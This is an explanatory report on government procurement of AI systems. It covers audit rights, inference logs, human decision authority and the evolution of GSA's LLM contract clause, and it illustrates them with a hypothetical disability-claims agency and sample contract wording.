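# Audit rights, inference logs and human decision authority in government AI contracts

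## What it means for a government to control an AI system it does not own

Public agencies buy much of the artificial intelligence they use from private companies. Typically the company builds the system, runs it on its own or rented computers, and can change it while the agency relies on it. The agency remains answerable for the decisions it makes with the system. Agencies try to control these systems through their contracts. Three requirements recur: a right to audit the supplier and its system, a record of what the system did each time someone used it, and a rule that a named person makes the decision.

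In the United States, 41 federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, five times the 2023 figure, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, which broadly means that the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Many of the reported uses are still plans or prototypes. According to the official count in Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), 1,818 of 3,611 have reached at least the pilot stage. Contractors were involved in developing 72% of the deployed systems for which agencies disclosed the developer.

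### How the model reaches the agency

A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and produces language in response to prompts. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to Stanford figures in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. An agency that wants a capable model therefore usually buys access to a company's model.

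That purchase may involve several suppliers. The developer trains the model, the host runs it on servers, and the integrator builds the product that officials use. One company can fill more than one of these roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes how OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and also provides the application, whereas Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, which Mistral developed.

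US agencies often buy from a catalogue of pre-approved vendors that the General Services Administration (GSA), the main civilian purchasing agency, maintains. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the catalogue in August 2025. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* explains that developers awaiting federal security accreditation had also been reaching agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

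Agencies sometimes acquire AI they did not request. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that met no stated requirement. GAO warns that agencies that acquire AI this way, without contract terms written for it, run a higher risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

### One disability claim, from the screen to the model and back

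In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency decides 10,000 disability claims a month, or about 500 each working day. An integrator has sold it a product that runs on a hosted LLM. The product recommends granting or refusing each claim, and a caseworker signs the decision. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a real system, Automated Decision Support, to assess veterans' benefits claims.

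Suppose a caseworker opens the claim of a warehouse worker with a back injury. The agency controls which claims go through the product and which staff may use it, and it can tell them to stop. It can see the file that goes in, but the screen does not show what happens to the file next.

The integrator's software turns the file into a prompt. It selects passages from the medical reports, adds the eligibility rules, and puts a system prompt in front, which contains standing instructions that the caseworker does not normally see. The integrator can read and rewrite all of this. One new sentence about how to treat gaps in a medical record could shift recommendations across the whole caseload. If it changed two in every hundred from grant to refusal, 200 more people a month would be recommended for refusal, and the caseworker's screen would look the same. Other companies in the chain can add instructions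 too, often without the agency's knowledge. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, points out that an organisation which notices bias cannot tell whether its own prompt, an earlier one or the combination caused it.

The prompt now goes to the host, whose servers run the trained model once from input to output, a step called inference. The model and the account settings determine what the host keeps. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers many developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to the general AWS documentation, *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts the developer cannot access, so the developer does not see prompts or answers.

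AWS staff, however, may see prompts and answers, because some developers make human review a condition of access to their models and AWS carries out the review. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Data retention*. A customer that forbids storage gets an error instead of an answer, unless it has qualified for an exemption. If the integrator holds the account, the integrator decides whether to allow storage. The warehouse worker's medical history could then be stored on AWS's servers without anyone at the agency having decided to allow it.

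In this arrangement the developer never sees the claim, but its training of the model helped determine how the model weighs a surgeon's letter against a missed appointment. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that developers regularly release new versions, change configurations and discontinue older products, and that an integrator may depend on them for news of changes and security incidents.

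A supplier also runs a safety stack of refusals, filters, classifiers and monitoring around its model. The procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) explains in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* that some refusals come from the model's training and others from the controls around it, and that the two are hard to separate. If the product declines to summarise a psychiatric report that mentions suicide, the agency may not know which supplier could fix the problem.

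The answer returns through the host to the integrator's software, which displays a recommendation to refuse the claim and a paragraph of reasons. The caseworker can accept the recommendation, overrule it or ask the claimant for more evidence. Her signature turns the recommendation into a decision, and the agency sends the letter in its own name. She has the authority to decide but very little information about how the system produced the reasons.

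*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this difficulty the "accountability horizon", a term from a 2023 paper by Cobbe and colleagues. Each participant sees little of any company beyond its own contractual partners. The benefits agency has a contract with the integrator and perhaps with nobody else. Asking each supplier to check its own part may not be enough either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that some risks arise from the interaction of components and appear only once the system is in use.

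### The powers to inspect, constrain and replace

Control over such a system covers three powers. The first is the power to inspect, which means finding out what the system consists of, how well it performs and what it did in a given case. With this power, the benefits agency could discover that the integrator switched models in March and that recommended refusals rose the same week.

The power to constrain is the ability to set and enforce limits on what the system does and what people do with its output. For example, the agency might forbid the supplier from changing the model without notice, or require a caseworker to review every refusal. The power to replace is the ability to stop using the system and continue the work with a different product or by hand. To do this, the agency needs its files and past results in a form that another supplier can read, and people to process claims in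 the meantime.

Legal title to the product would not give the agency all this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system built on a third party's model as a stack of layers in which different participants hold rights. Being named owner of the deployed system gives the agency no control over the layers beneath it. The agency would have more control if it ran an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, on its own hardware. It could then keep one version unchanged for years and store every prompt. But it would also need engineers to run the model, and it still would not know why training had produced a particular behavior.

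People disagree about how far a buyer should constrain a supplier. Tillipman uses "control" in a narrower sense, for terms that dictate how a vendor builds and operates its product. She contrasts it with governance, which protects visibility, testing, data boundaries and the right to leave. In her analysis of GSA's March 2026 draft contract clause, she defended governance but objected to much of the control. Vendors often block answers in sensitive areas because they do not trust the model there, so a buyer that orders them to lift those blocks may receive confident errors. She concedes that the best defence of the draft is that lighter terms depend on skills most agencies lack, and she proposes building those skills.

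The disability example suggests where the line might fall. The agency has a strong claim to set the grounds on which the product may recommend refusal, because applying the eligibility rules is the agency's own job. It has a weaker claim to dictate how the host monitors its servers for abuse.

### What each requirement is meant to supply

An audit right is a contractual or legal power to examine a supplier's records, documents or system, or to have someone else do so. It supports a government's power to inspect, mostly at the level of the company and the product. For example, the government can check which model is running, who tested it and on what cases, and whether the integrator has kept its promises about data.

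An inference log records each input to an AI system, the model and settings that ran, the output and what anyone did with it. The log lets the agency inspect individual claims. When the warehouse worker appeals, for example, the agency can reconstruct the recommendation that the caseworker saw. Staff can also search the log for breaches of a limit, or run a thousand past claims through a rival product before deciding whether to switch.

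Human decision authority is a rule that a named person, not the system, makes or can overturn a given decision, and has the power and means to do so. The rule applies at the last step of the process, so a caseworker who can reverse a refusal still cannot correct the system prompt that will produce the next one.

Audit rights, inference logs and human decision authority do not directly give an agency the power to replace an AI system. Audit findings and logs make a switch easier, since the agency can use them to work out what a new system has to match, but it has to secure the right to leave the contract, usable data exports and money for the new system separately.

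### Rights, means and remedies

To use a right granted by a contract, an agency also needs the technical means, staff who understand what they are looking at, and a remedy when the supplier fails to meet its obligations. The benefits agency might meet these needs as follows.

| Requirement | Right on paper | Technical means | Staff and remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit right | The agency may examine the integrator's test results and the product | A test account, and documents that the integrator can obtain from host and developer | An analyst who can judge the tests; payments the agency can withhold |
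| Inference log | The integrator must record every recommendation and hand the record over | Storage of the full prompt, model version and answer, in searchable form | Someone who reads samples before an appeal arrives; a penalty for missing records |
| Human decision authority | Only a caseworker may refuse a claim | A screen that shows the underlying evidence and lets her overrule | Enough time per claim; managers who accept disagreement with the product |

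Sometimes the contract does not include the right. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool for disaster planning under an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Officials told GAO that they then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The Federation of American Scientists classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida, and found that 5.3% concerned transparency, a category that includes audit rights and reporting duties. This is about 200 provisions, or fewer than one per contract on average. Outsiders cannot always see the contract terms. US Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had withheld the terms of its agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks.

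Technical means can fail for good reasons. For most models, Bedrock customers can choose a setting that stops AWS from writing prompts or answers to durable storage. An agency that handles medical files might well want that. An auditor with an unlimited right to the host's records would then find no text of any claim there, and would have to rely on whatever the integrator or the agency kept.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes an AI company's formal accountability from its control of the assets and processes that make an output reviewable and auditable. A company can remain formally accountable after losing that control, and so can a public body. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends that buyers secure access to documentation, operational data and evaluation results before deployment by making it a condition of purchase.

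A shortage of staff is the best-documented weakness. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed described limited access to technical experts. The team behind VA's Automated Decision Support struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor, a task that comes well before any audit. Brookings counted only 160 federal listings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

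Remedies depend on how precisely the contract describes the work. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables because the early contracts for Maven, a programme that analyses imagery to find potential military targets, lacked clear requirements. Agencies can also fail to follow the government's own rules. The White House budget office requires them to report the safeguards on high-impact AI systems, but Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the deployed systems in 2025.

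Even a broad right can be hard to exercise. The GSA clause is the final version of the text that Tillipman criticised. It has been in force since 19 October 2026 and lets the government suspend use of an LLM at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If the benefits agency suspended use but had too few caseworkers to assess files unaided, its backlog could approach 10,000 claims within a month.

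## How a requirement becomes a binding contract term

A government's requirements for inspecting or constraining an AI system bind a supplier only once they are in a contract the supplier has accepted. In the United States, these requirements usually begin as policy, when the president signs an executive order or the White House budget office sends agencies a memorandum. Such documents instruct officials, so a company that ignores one has not breached a contract by doing so.

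Officials write the policy into a solicitation, which invites companies to bid, and then into the contract's clauses. Many agencies buy by placing an order under a framework contract that GSA has already signed, and the order can add terms. The winning company, known as the prime contractor, then signs subcontracts with the other suppliers it needs or accepts their standard terms.

Suppose policy requires the benefits agency to keep every AI recommendation traceable. The contracting officer, who has authority to sign for the government, may leave this requirement out of the contract because she does not know that the product contains an LLM. Even if she includes it, the order may weaken it, the integrator's terms of service may contradict it, and the host may never learn of it. GSA wrote its standard clause on LLM systems partly to close these gaps, and the clause went through three public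 versions in seven months.

### From the March draft to the September text

GSA first circulated a clause in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026). The version that drew controversy appeared on 6 March. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) reports that GSA released it through the comment process for a routine update of its catalogue contracts, not through formal rulemaking, and gave companies two weeks to respond. GSA later extended the deadline to 3 April.

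That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contracting officers to insert it in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term it left undefined. It prohibited AI components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. It also gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing work because of a supplier's own discretionary policies. The timing made the licence contentious. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the government had recently ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute between the company and the Department of Defense over a demand to allow its use for "all lawful purposes".

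On 17 June GSA published a second draft in the Federal Register. It covered only LLMs. Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that this draft dropped the ban on refusals. The draft also softened the ban on foreign components into a preference for American systems. After a listening session in July and more than 75 comments, GSA issued the final text on 28 September.

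| Point | March draft | June proposal | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts where an LLM processes Government Data, except common commercial products and incidental use | Products where the LLM is a "material feature" and Government Data goes directly in or comes out |
| Other suppliers | Prime contractor answers for them all | Four defined roles, each with its own companion clause | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle Government Data |
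| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure both | A duty to ensure both, with no softening words | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Conflict with supplier terms | The clause wins | The clause wins | The clause wins, but yields to law and mandatory government clauses |

GSA made concessions on who had to comply and how much effort they had to make. It kept its position that a supplier's terms of service cannot override the clause, so the bottom row of the table hardly changed.

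### A clause issued by memo

The September text is a class deviation, an approved departure from a published regulation for a whole class of contracts. It rests on a memorandum by Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, that GSA first issued in January and has updated as it rewrites its purchasing rules. The memorandum, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), tells GSA's contracting staff to follow the deviation instead of the codified regulation. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation through a rulemaking with public notice and comment.

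Once a supplier and the government have signed a contract containing the clause, it binds them like any other term, and a later change of GSA policy would not by itself remove it. However, another memo could withdraw the clause from future contracts without the public process that repealing a regulation normally requires.

New GSA solicitations have had to include the clause since 19 October 2026, but contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts. Koses allows them to do so only "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the supplier gets something of value in return. If the benefits agency signed with its integrator in 2025, it may have to pay for the clause or give up something else. MeriTalk reports that GSA is adding the clause to its catalogue contracts through periodic updates and mass modifications. The first update to include it was due on 6 November.

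People who otherwise agree about much of the clause disagree about the shortcut. In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Tillipman defended it, arguing that the government had gone too long without adequate protections and that industry had had its chance to comment. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought GSA should have done the rulemaking first. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns on civil liberties online, worried that the officials who must apply the clause might not be ready for it. His worry looks the most serious for the benefits agency, because its contracting officer has to decide whether the clause applies at all, and the test is not simple.

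### Which purchases the clause covers

For the clause to apply, the government must be buying a product in which LLM functionality is a "material feature", and Government Data (the inputs and outputs that the government owns) must go directly into the LLM or come out of it. Chatbots, agentic systems and LLM-enabled document tools can all qualify, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The claims product easily meets both conditions.

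Two kinds of use are exempt. The first is a contractor's internal use of an LLM in systems that the government neither buys nor accesses, even if some Government Data incidentally passes through them. A consultancy that reads claim files with its own LLM and gives the agency a written opinion could argue that this exemption applies. The second is the use of a product in which the LLM is "incidental or ancillary". The unrequested chatbot that came with GSA's building-maintenance software might well count as incidental.

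In either case the clause drops out of the contract by its own wording, without a signed amendment. This spares contracting officers from striking it out of hundreds of purchases where it makes no sense. But a supplier and an agency can hold the same signed contract and disagree about whether the clause is in it, and the agency might discover this only when it first tries to use a right. Holland & Knight warned that the similar exceptions in the June draft were not self-defining and that companies would test their limits. The September wording is more detailed but still sets no measurable threshold for "material" or "incidental".

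Contracting officers can specify that the clause applies despite an exemption, so an agency that wants it to cover a minor chatbot can name the chatbot in the order. They first need to know the chatbot exists, which they could learn by asking vendors in the solicitation to identify every LLM in the product.

### When the supplier's own terms say something else

Commercial software comes with its supplier's terms. The supplier may attach them to the bid, or a user may accept them by ticking a box at first login. Koses counts both forms as commercial supplier agreements. Such terms often let the supplier change the service or limit what customers may test.

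An order of precedence determines which document controls when parts of a contract conflict. Federal purchases of commercial products use a standard ranking, with the schedule of supplies and services at the top. The March draft placed the GSA clause in that top rank. In the September text, the clause supplements the standard commercial clause without replacing it, and law and mandatory contract clauses take precedence over it. It still overrides the contractor's commercial agreements, including terms that a user accepts with a click, as Mondaq (2026) points out.

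Suppliers objected that federal rules for commercial purchases are supposed to follow ordinary commercial practice, and many had planned to sell on their standard terms. The objection has some force where a company serves thousands of customers from one system and cannot run a separate version for each. It is weaker against a rule that sets which document takes precedence. Without such a rule, a supplier could promise in the contract to notify the agency of model changes, but reserve the right to change models at will in terms posted on a web page.

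Even a strong precedence rule has limits. It resolves conflicts between terms, so it may not help where the government's terms do not address a subject. If the integrator's terms forbid customers to publish test results and no government term deals with publication, the prohibition probably stands. A precedence rule in the agency's contract also binds only the agency and the integrator. The host has a separate contract with the integrator, and a ranking of documents that the host never signed does not change what it agreed to do.

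### Getting the duty to the host and the developer

Only a flow-down, which requires the prime contractor to put the same terms into its subcontracts, can close this last gap. In June GSA proposed flow-downs by role, with separate companion clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The proposal left prime contractors answerable for AI companies that might have no contract with the government and, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, "may not even know they are supporting a federal contract".

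The September text instead requires the prime contractor to flow the clause down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, to the extent that they handle Government Data. Nvidia had pressed for this approach. Its executive Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop. The final text keeps the old role names, but GSA removed their definitions and the companion clauses. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether revised ones will follow.

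The data test makes sense for privacy, because whoever stores the warehouse worker's medical history has duties to protect and delete it, and a company that never receives it does not. The test works less well for traceability and model changes. In the Bedrock arrangement, the flow-down reaches AWS, which handles the claim, but apparently doesn't reach the developer, which trained the model and decides when to replace it but never receives the claim.

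The integrator remains accountable to the agency for the whole product, but it may not know about changes that the developer keeps to itself. The clause requires the integrator to use "best efforts" in vetting its subcontractors, and Wiley Rein lists flow-downs, documented vetting, and attestations (signed statements by subcontractors that they comply) as accepted evidence. An attestation helps in a later dispute, but it involves no inspection.

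Open models complicate the chain further. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, called the June flow-down duties unworkable for open-weight developers (PSC 2026). A developer that has published its model's weights online may have no relationship with the integrator that downloads them. GSA responded with a partial exemption, under which prime contractors need not pass down the rules on foreign origin and control for open-source components or for fully open models, whose code and training data are also public. The exemption does not cover models that make only their weights public.

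### "Reasonable", "best" and "upon request"

A duty can go through all these steps and still require very little because of a few qualifying words. In the March draft of the GSA clause, the human oversight duty required the contractor to "provide a means" for the government to implement oversight, intervention and traceability. The September text, which MeriTalk quotes, requires only a "commercially reasonable" means, and only for "the contracted use case".

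"Commercially reasonable" ties the duty to what a sensible business would do, given the cost. If the benefits agency wants every prompt kept in a searchable store, the integrator can argue that a monthly summary is enough because its other customers accept one, though it might not win. The parties would then be disputing what was reasonable rather than simply checking whether the store existed, and lawyers may need a year to settle that while the agency goes on deciding claims.

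American courts have not consistently distinguished "best efforts" from "reasonable efforts", though contract lawyers often treat "best efforts" as stricter. Both terms concern a party's conduct rather than the result, so an integrator that properly tried but failed to obtain the developer's test reports has met its duty, even though the agency doesn't have them.

The words "upon request" also weaken a requirement, though less visibly. Under the March draft, the contractor had to hand over documents only "upon Government request", and only "existing commercial documentation". It owed nothing until the government asked, and did not have to write a document if no suitable one existed. That works for an agency with an analyst who knows what to ask for, but at other agencies the duty can go unused for the life of the contract.

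The wording of some deadlines also weakens them. Legal 500 lists a 72-hour limit for reporting a material violation of the clause, counted from the contractor's "actual knowledge". The 72 hours may therefore never start for a company that does not look for violations.

A qualifier is appropriate when the contractor does not control the outcome of a duty. An integrator, for example, cannot promise what a developer will disclose. If the government insists on an absolute promise, a careful company will raise its price or decline to bid, but careless companies will sign anyway. The contractor does write the prompts and receive the answers, so there is little reason to soften its duty to keep them.

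### What the companies and the campaigners wanted

Most of the pressure on GSA's drafts came from companies that wanted them narrower, and their arguments were largely about whether companies could comply. BSA, a software trade association, asked GSA to limit the clause to developers of LLMs and to widen the exception for commercial products. It argued that service providers that had not built a custom system for the government would probably be unable to comply. PSC wanted a phased timetable and less compliance work. Palantir, which sells data software to the government, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

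BSA and Nvidia wanted to narrow the clause in opposite directions, and adopting both proposals would have exempted nearly everyone in the benefits agency's supply chain. A clause limited to developers would cover the company that trained the claims model but exempt the one that stores the claims. GSA chose to tie the clause to data handling, which left the developer further out of reach.

Civil-society groups supported some of the requirements and opposed others. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239 7001* (2026) praised the March duty on oversight, intervention and traceability as "strong and necessary" and asked GSA to keep it. GSA kept the duty but softened its wording. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the rules on "unbiased AI principles", which barred suppliers from encoding ideological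 judgements. They argued that an administration could use such vague terms to punish vendors for answers it disliked.

Narrowing the text arguably improved it here. "Ideological" has no agreed test, so a supplier could not know in advance whether it complied. The final clause replaces most of that language with a reasonable-efforts standard for accuracy and objectivity. It still reserves the government's right to evaluate an LLM for "unsolicited ideological content", and McSherry told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what this meant. Anex-Ries called the result a better balance, though he thought officials could still use it to pressure a vendor.

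The coverage test is harder to defend because an agency cannot easily tell in advance which small feature will matter, though it is sensible to protect agencies from duties they do not need. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about boiler maintenance seems harmless until the supplier connects it to the staff directory.

### Model clauses in Europe and Australia

European work on standard clauses began in 2018, when Amsterdam developed a set for municipalities that buy algorithmic systems. The clauses focus on transparency, which they divide by purpose: information about the choices and data behind the system, technical information for examining how it works, and explanations that residents can use to challenge a decision. Suppliers must cooperate with audits, and confidentiality terms address their concern about losing trade secrets. Other municipalities can choose whether to adopt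 the clauses.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement were developed from Amsterdam's. A community of procurement specialists updated them in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. One version covers systems the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter one covers the rest. The high-risk version follows the Act's list of requirements. The supplier must design the system to record events automatically while it runs and to let people oversee it effectively. The parties set out the specific oversight measures in an annex. The supplier must also cooperate with an audit by the public body or someone acting for it.

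Use of the EU clauses is voluntary, even where the AI Act imposes duties on the supplier. The clauses are designed to be attached as a schedule to a main contract, and they leave payment, liability and applicable law to that contract. A public body that attaches them to a weak contract gets a detailed list of duties but may have no useful remedy if the supplier breaches them.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets rules for government technology, publishes model AI clauses that buyers can adapt but do not have to use. The clauses distinguish between sellers that use AI to perform a service and sellers that supply an AI system. When a seller uses AI to perform a service, the buyer mainly wants to know about the AI, approve it and have records of its use. Terms about the system's design, including human oversight, matter more when the seller supplies the system. The Australian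 clauses cover a contractor's internal use of AI, which the GSA clause largely leaves out.

The GSA clause has an advantage over all of these because GSA's contracting officers must use it when its conditions are met. The EU high-risk clauses cover oversight and logging more fully, but they bind a supplier only if a buyer chooses them and the supplier agrees. An American agency drafting its own order could borrow from their annexes, which encourage the parties to write down specific measures.

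### Rewriting one requirement for the claims agency

The final GSA wording on oversight begins "The LLM shall provide". An LLM is not a party to the contract and cannot owe anybody a duty. A court would presumably read the sentence as an obligation on the contractor, but the benefits agency need not wait for a court. It can take the traceability part and add a precise term to its order:

> Within 24 hours of producing a recommendation, the Contractor shall deliver a record of it to the Agency's storage account. The record shall contain the claim number, the complete prompt with all standing instructions that the Contractor or its subcontractors added, the model's name and version, and the recommendation as the caseworker saw it. Each month the Agency will compare the records with its own list of claims sent to the product, and will check 50 records of its choice for completeness. The Contractor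 shall receive no fee for a recommendation without a complete record, and shall pay the Agency $80 toward the cost of deciding that claim again. If more than 100 records in a month are missing or incomplete, the Agency may stop sending claims, at no charge, until the Contractor has delivered complete records for a test set of 200 claims. The Contractor shall place matching duties on every subcontractor that holds any part of the record.

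The term now places the duty on the integrator, which signed the contract, and specifies a record with four named parts. The deadline runs from an event that both sides can date. The agency checks the log against its own list of claims, because a count from the integrator could omit the same recommendations as the log. At 10,000 claims a month, the threshold of 100 allows a failure rate of 1%, which is enough to cover an ordinary outage.

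The remedy starts small so that the agency will use it. Sixty missing records would cost the integrator $4,800 and the fees for those claims, and no official would have to threaten to terminate the contract. The $80 per record should be based on an estimate of a caseworker's time, since American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant only to punish.

The integrator will probably object to the words "all standing instructions", because the host may add some that the integrator cannot see. This objection is fair, and the parties should settle it before signature. The integrator could obtain the instructions from the host or choose another host. Failing that, the parties could write an exception for instructions that the host refuses in writing to disclose, so that the agency at least knows which part of the record it will never receive.

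## Audit rights over documents and records

Suppose the integrator signs that term and complete records begin to arrive. In March, recommended refusals jump. The agency's analyst finds that someone added a sentence about gaps in medical records to the standing instructions on the same day. The records do not show who at the integrator approved the sentence, whether anyone tested it on old claims first, or what the results were. That information is in the integrator's change approvals and test reports, and the agency needs an audit right to read them.

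### The parts of an audit right

A contract may grant an audit right in one line, such as "the Agency may audit the Contractor's relevant records on reasonable notice". The parties may later disagree about what nearly every word means, so the benefits agency could settle the main points before it signs.

| Part of the right | Wording that gives little | Wording the agency could use |
|---|---|---|
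| Who may audit | "The Agency" | Agency staff, its inspector general, or an outside expert who does not work for a competitor |
| What they may see | "Relevant records" | Every version of the prompt, change approvals, test results including failures, and incident reports |
| What triggers an audit | Reasonable suspicion of a breach | Once a year for any reason, and again after a model change, an incident or a jump in refusals |
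| Notice | 30 days | Ten working days, or two after an incident, with a duty to preserve records from the day of notice |
| Cost | The agency pays | Each side pays its own costs, but the integrator pays for both if the audit finds a material breach |
| Confidentiality | Auditors may tell nobody | Auditors protect marked secrets, but may report findings to appeal bodies, GAO and Congress |
| Subcontractors | No mention | The same access to the host's records about the claims product |
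| After a finding | The parties "discuss" it | A written reply in ten working days, a dated correction, and a list of every affected claim |

Requiring reasonable suspicion before an audit can make the audit right useless. If refusals rose in March, the integrator could argue that a different group of people had applied and that the agency's suspicion was therefore unreasonable. The agency would then need the test reports to justify its suspicion, but could not obtain them until it had done so. A yearly audit that requires no reason avoids this dispute.

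Notice periods matter more for software than for paper accounts. During a 30-day notice period, the product would issue about 10,000 more recommendations. The integrator might also erase the test results as part of its routine deletion, unless the contract requires it to stop deleting during that period.

Suppose the audit confirms that the new sentence changed some recommendations from grant to refusal. Reporting this only to the integrator's managers does not help the people affected. The agency made those decisions, so it has to reopen them, and it can do so only if the contract requires the integrator to supply the list of affected claims.

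An audit right is broader than a right to receive documents, which lets the supplier choose what to send. For example, an auditor who reads an approval email that mentions a failed test can ask for the records of that test.

### Why ordinary audit law follows the money

The US government has long had rights to examine its contractors' records, which it designed mainly to catch overcharging. For commercial contracts, the long-standing wording of paragraph (d) of 52.212-5 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, gives the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, access to the contractor's "directly pertinent records involving transactions related to this contract". This right applies to negotiated contracts above a threshold, which rose to $350,000 in October 2025, and generally lasts until three years after final payment. Agencies have been replacing parts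 of the FAR through deviations since 2025, so a new order may include this right under a different number or in different wording. The benefits agency has to read the text in its own contract.

The provision defines records broadly, to include data of any type and in any form. But it does not require the contractor to create or keep a record that it would not keep in the ordinary course of business or under another law. If the integrator never writes up its tests, it has no test records to give the Comptroller General and does not breach the provision. An agency that wants to audit the tests has to require the integrator to document them.

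The words "directly pertinent" set another limit. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court interpreted similar words in fixed-price contracts for medicines. It allowed GAO to examine records of direct costs, such as manufacturing, but not records of research, marketing and administration costs unless Merck had allocated those costs to the contracts. The case concerned cost records, so it does not settle how the words apply to AI records, but a developer could argue by analogy that the tests it ran while training a model for all its customers belong to its general research. The integrator's prompt for the claims product would be easier to obtain, because the integrator wrote it for this contract.

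The Comptroller General works for Congress, so the agency cannot order GAO to open an audit. FAR 52.212-5 also does not require the integrator to pass the Comptroller General's audit right down to commercial subcontractors, so the host may never have agreed to it. Contracting officers have their own audit clause, FAR 52.215-2, but they use it mostly to check costs when the price depends on them. It usually does not cover fixed-price purchases of commercial products. GSA's catalogue contracts have long let GSA examine records for overbilling, billing errors and unpaid fees. These powers would let officials check whether the integrator charged the right price for 10,000 recommendations, but not whether the recommendations were sound.

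Audit rights are limited in this way because Congress wanted commercial companies to sell to the government without building special accounting systems, and it relied on competition to keep prices fair. That approach works for a printer, which stays much the same after delivery. It works less well for the claims product, because the integrator can change it every week and charge the same price.

The Pentagon often buys new technology through prototype agreements under 10 U.S.C. 4022, which are exempt from most procurement rules, including the FAR. The statute requires any such agreement with payments above $5 million to let the Comptroller General examine the records of any party and of any other entity that takes part in the work. As written, this requirement reaches further down the supply chain than the commercial provision does.

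However, the requirement has three broad exceptions. It does not apply to a company that, in the previous year, made no other agreement giving the government audit access. If a company's only federal agreements in that year were for prototypes or similar arrangements, the Comptroller General may see only the types of record that those agreements opened to inspection. The head of the contracting office can also waive the requirement in the public interest after notifying Congress and the Comptroller General. Congress wrote these exceptions to attract companies that had never worked for the government. A large AI developer with many federal customers will probably find it hard to qualify for the first two.

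### What the White House and the Pentagon make suppliers disclose

Disclosure rules written for LLMs are more relevant to the agency's question about the new sentence. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memorandum M-26-04), Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office (OMB), told agencies what to request from vendors when they buy an LLM. The memorandum implements the president's order that LLMs the government buys be truthful and ideologically neutral. It exempts national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

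Agencies must request four things in every solicitation for an LLM: the developer's acceptable use policy, which describes permitted uses; a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores; user guides; and a way for users to report bad outputs. An ordinary inbox is enough for the last. Developers tend to publish most of this anyway, and none of it would help the benefits agency understand what happened in March.

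Agencies may ask for more when the planned use calls for it. Vought's longer list includes:

- system prompts, especially instructions on how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory
- the types of output that filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests
- training that took place outside the United States, and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators
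- prompts, filters and further training that a vendor added to another company's model.

The first and last items fit the claims product well. The integrator's sentence about gaps in medical records is an instruction on how to respond to incomplete information, and the integrator added it to another company's model. But the longer list is optional, and Vought advises agencies to limit such requests to matters directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality. He also warns that resellers and integrators may be able to provide less, because they depend on the developer's cooperation.

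Timing also limits the benefit, because an agency that collected the prompt before it signed in 2025 would have a copy without the March sentence. In a footnote, Vought suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components. The benefits agency would do better to require these updates in the contract and to specify that they cover prompt changes.

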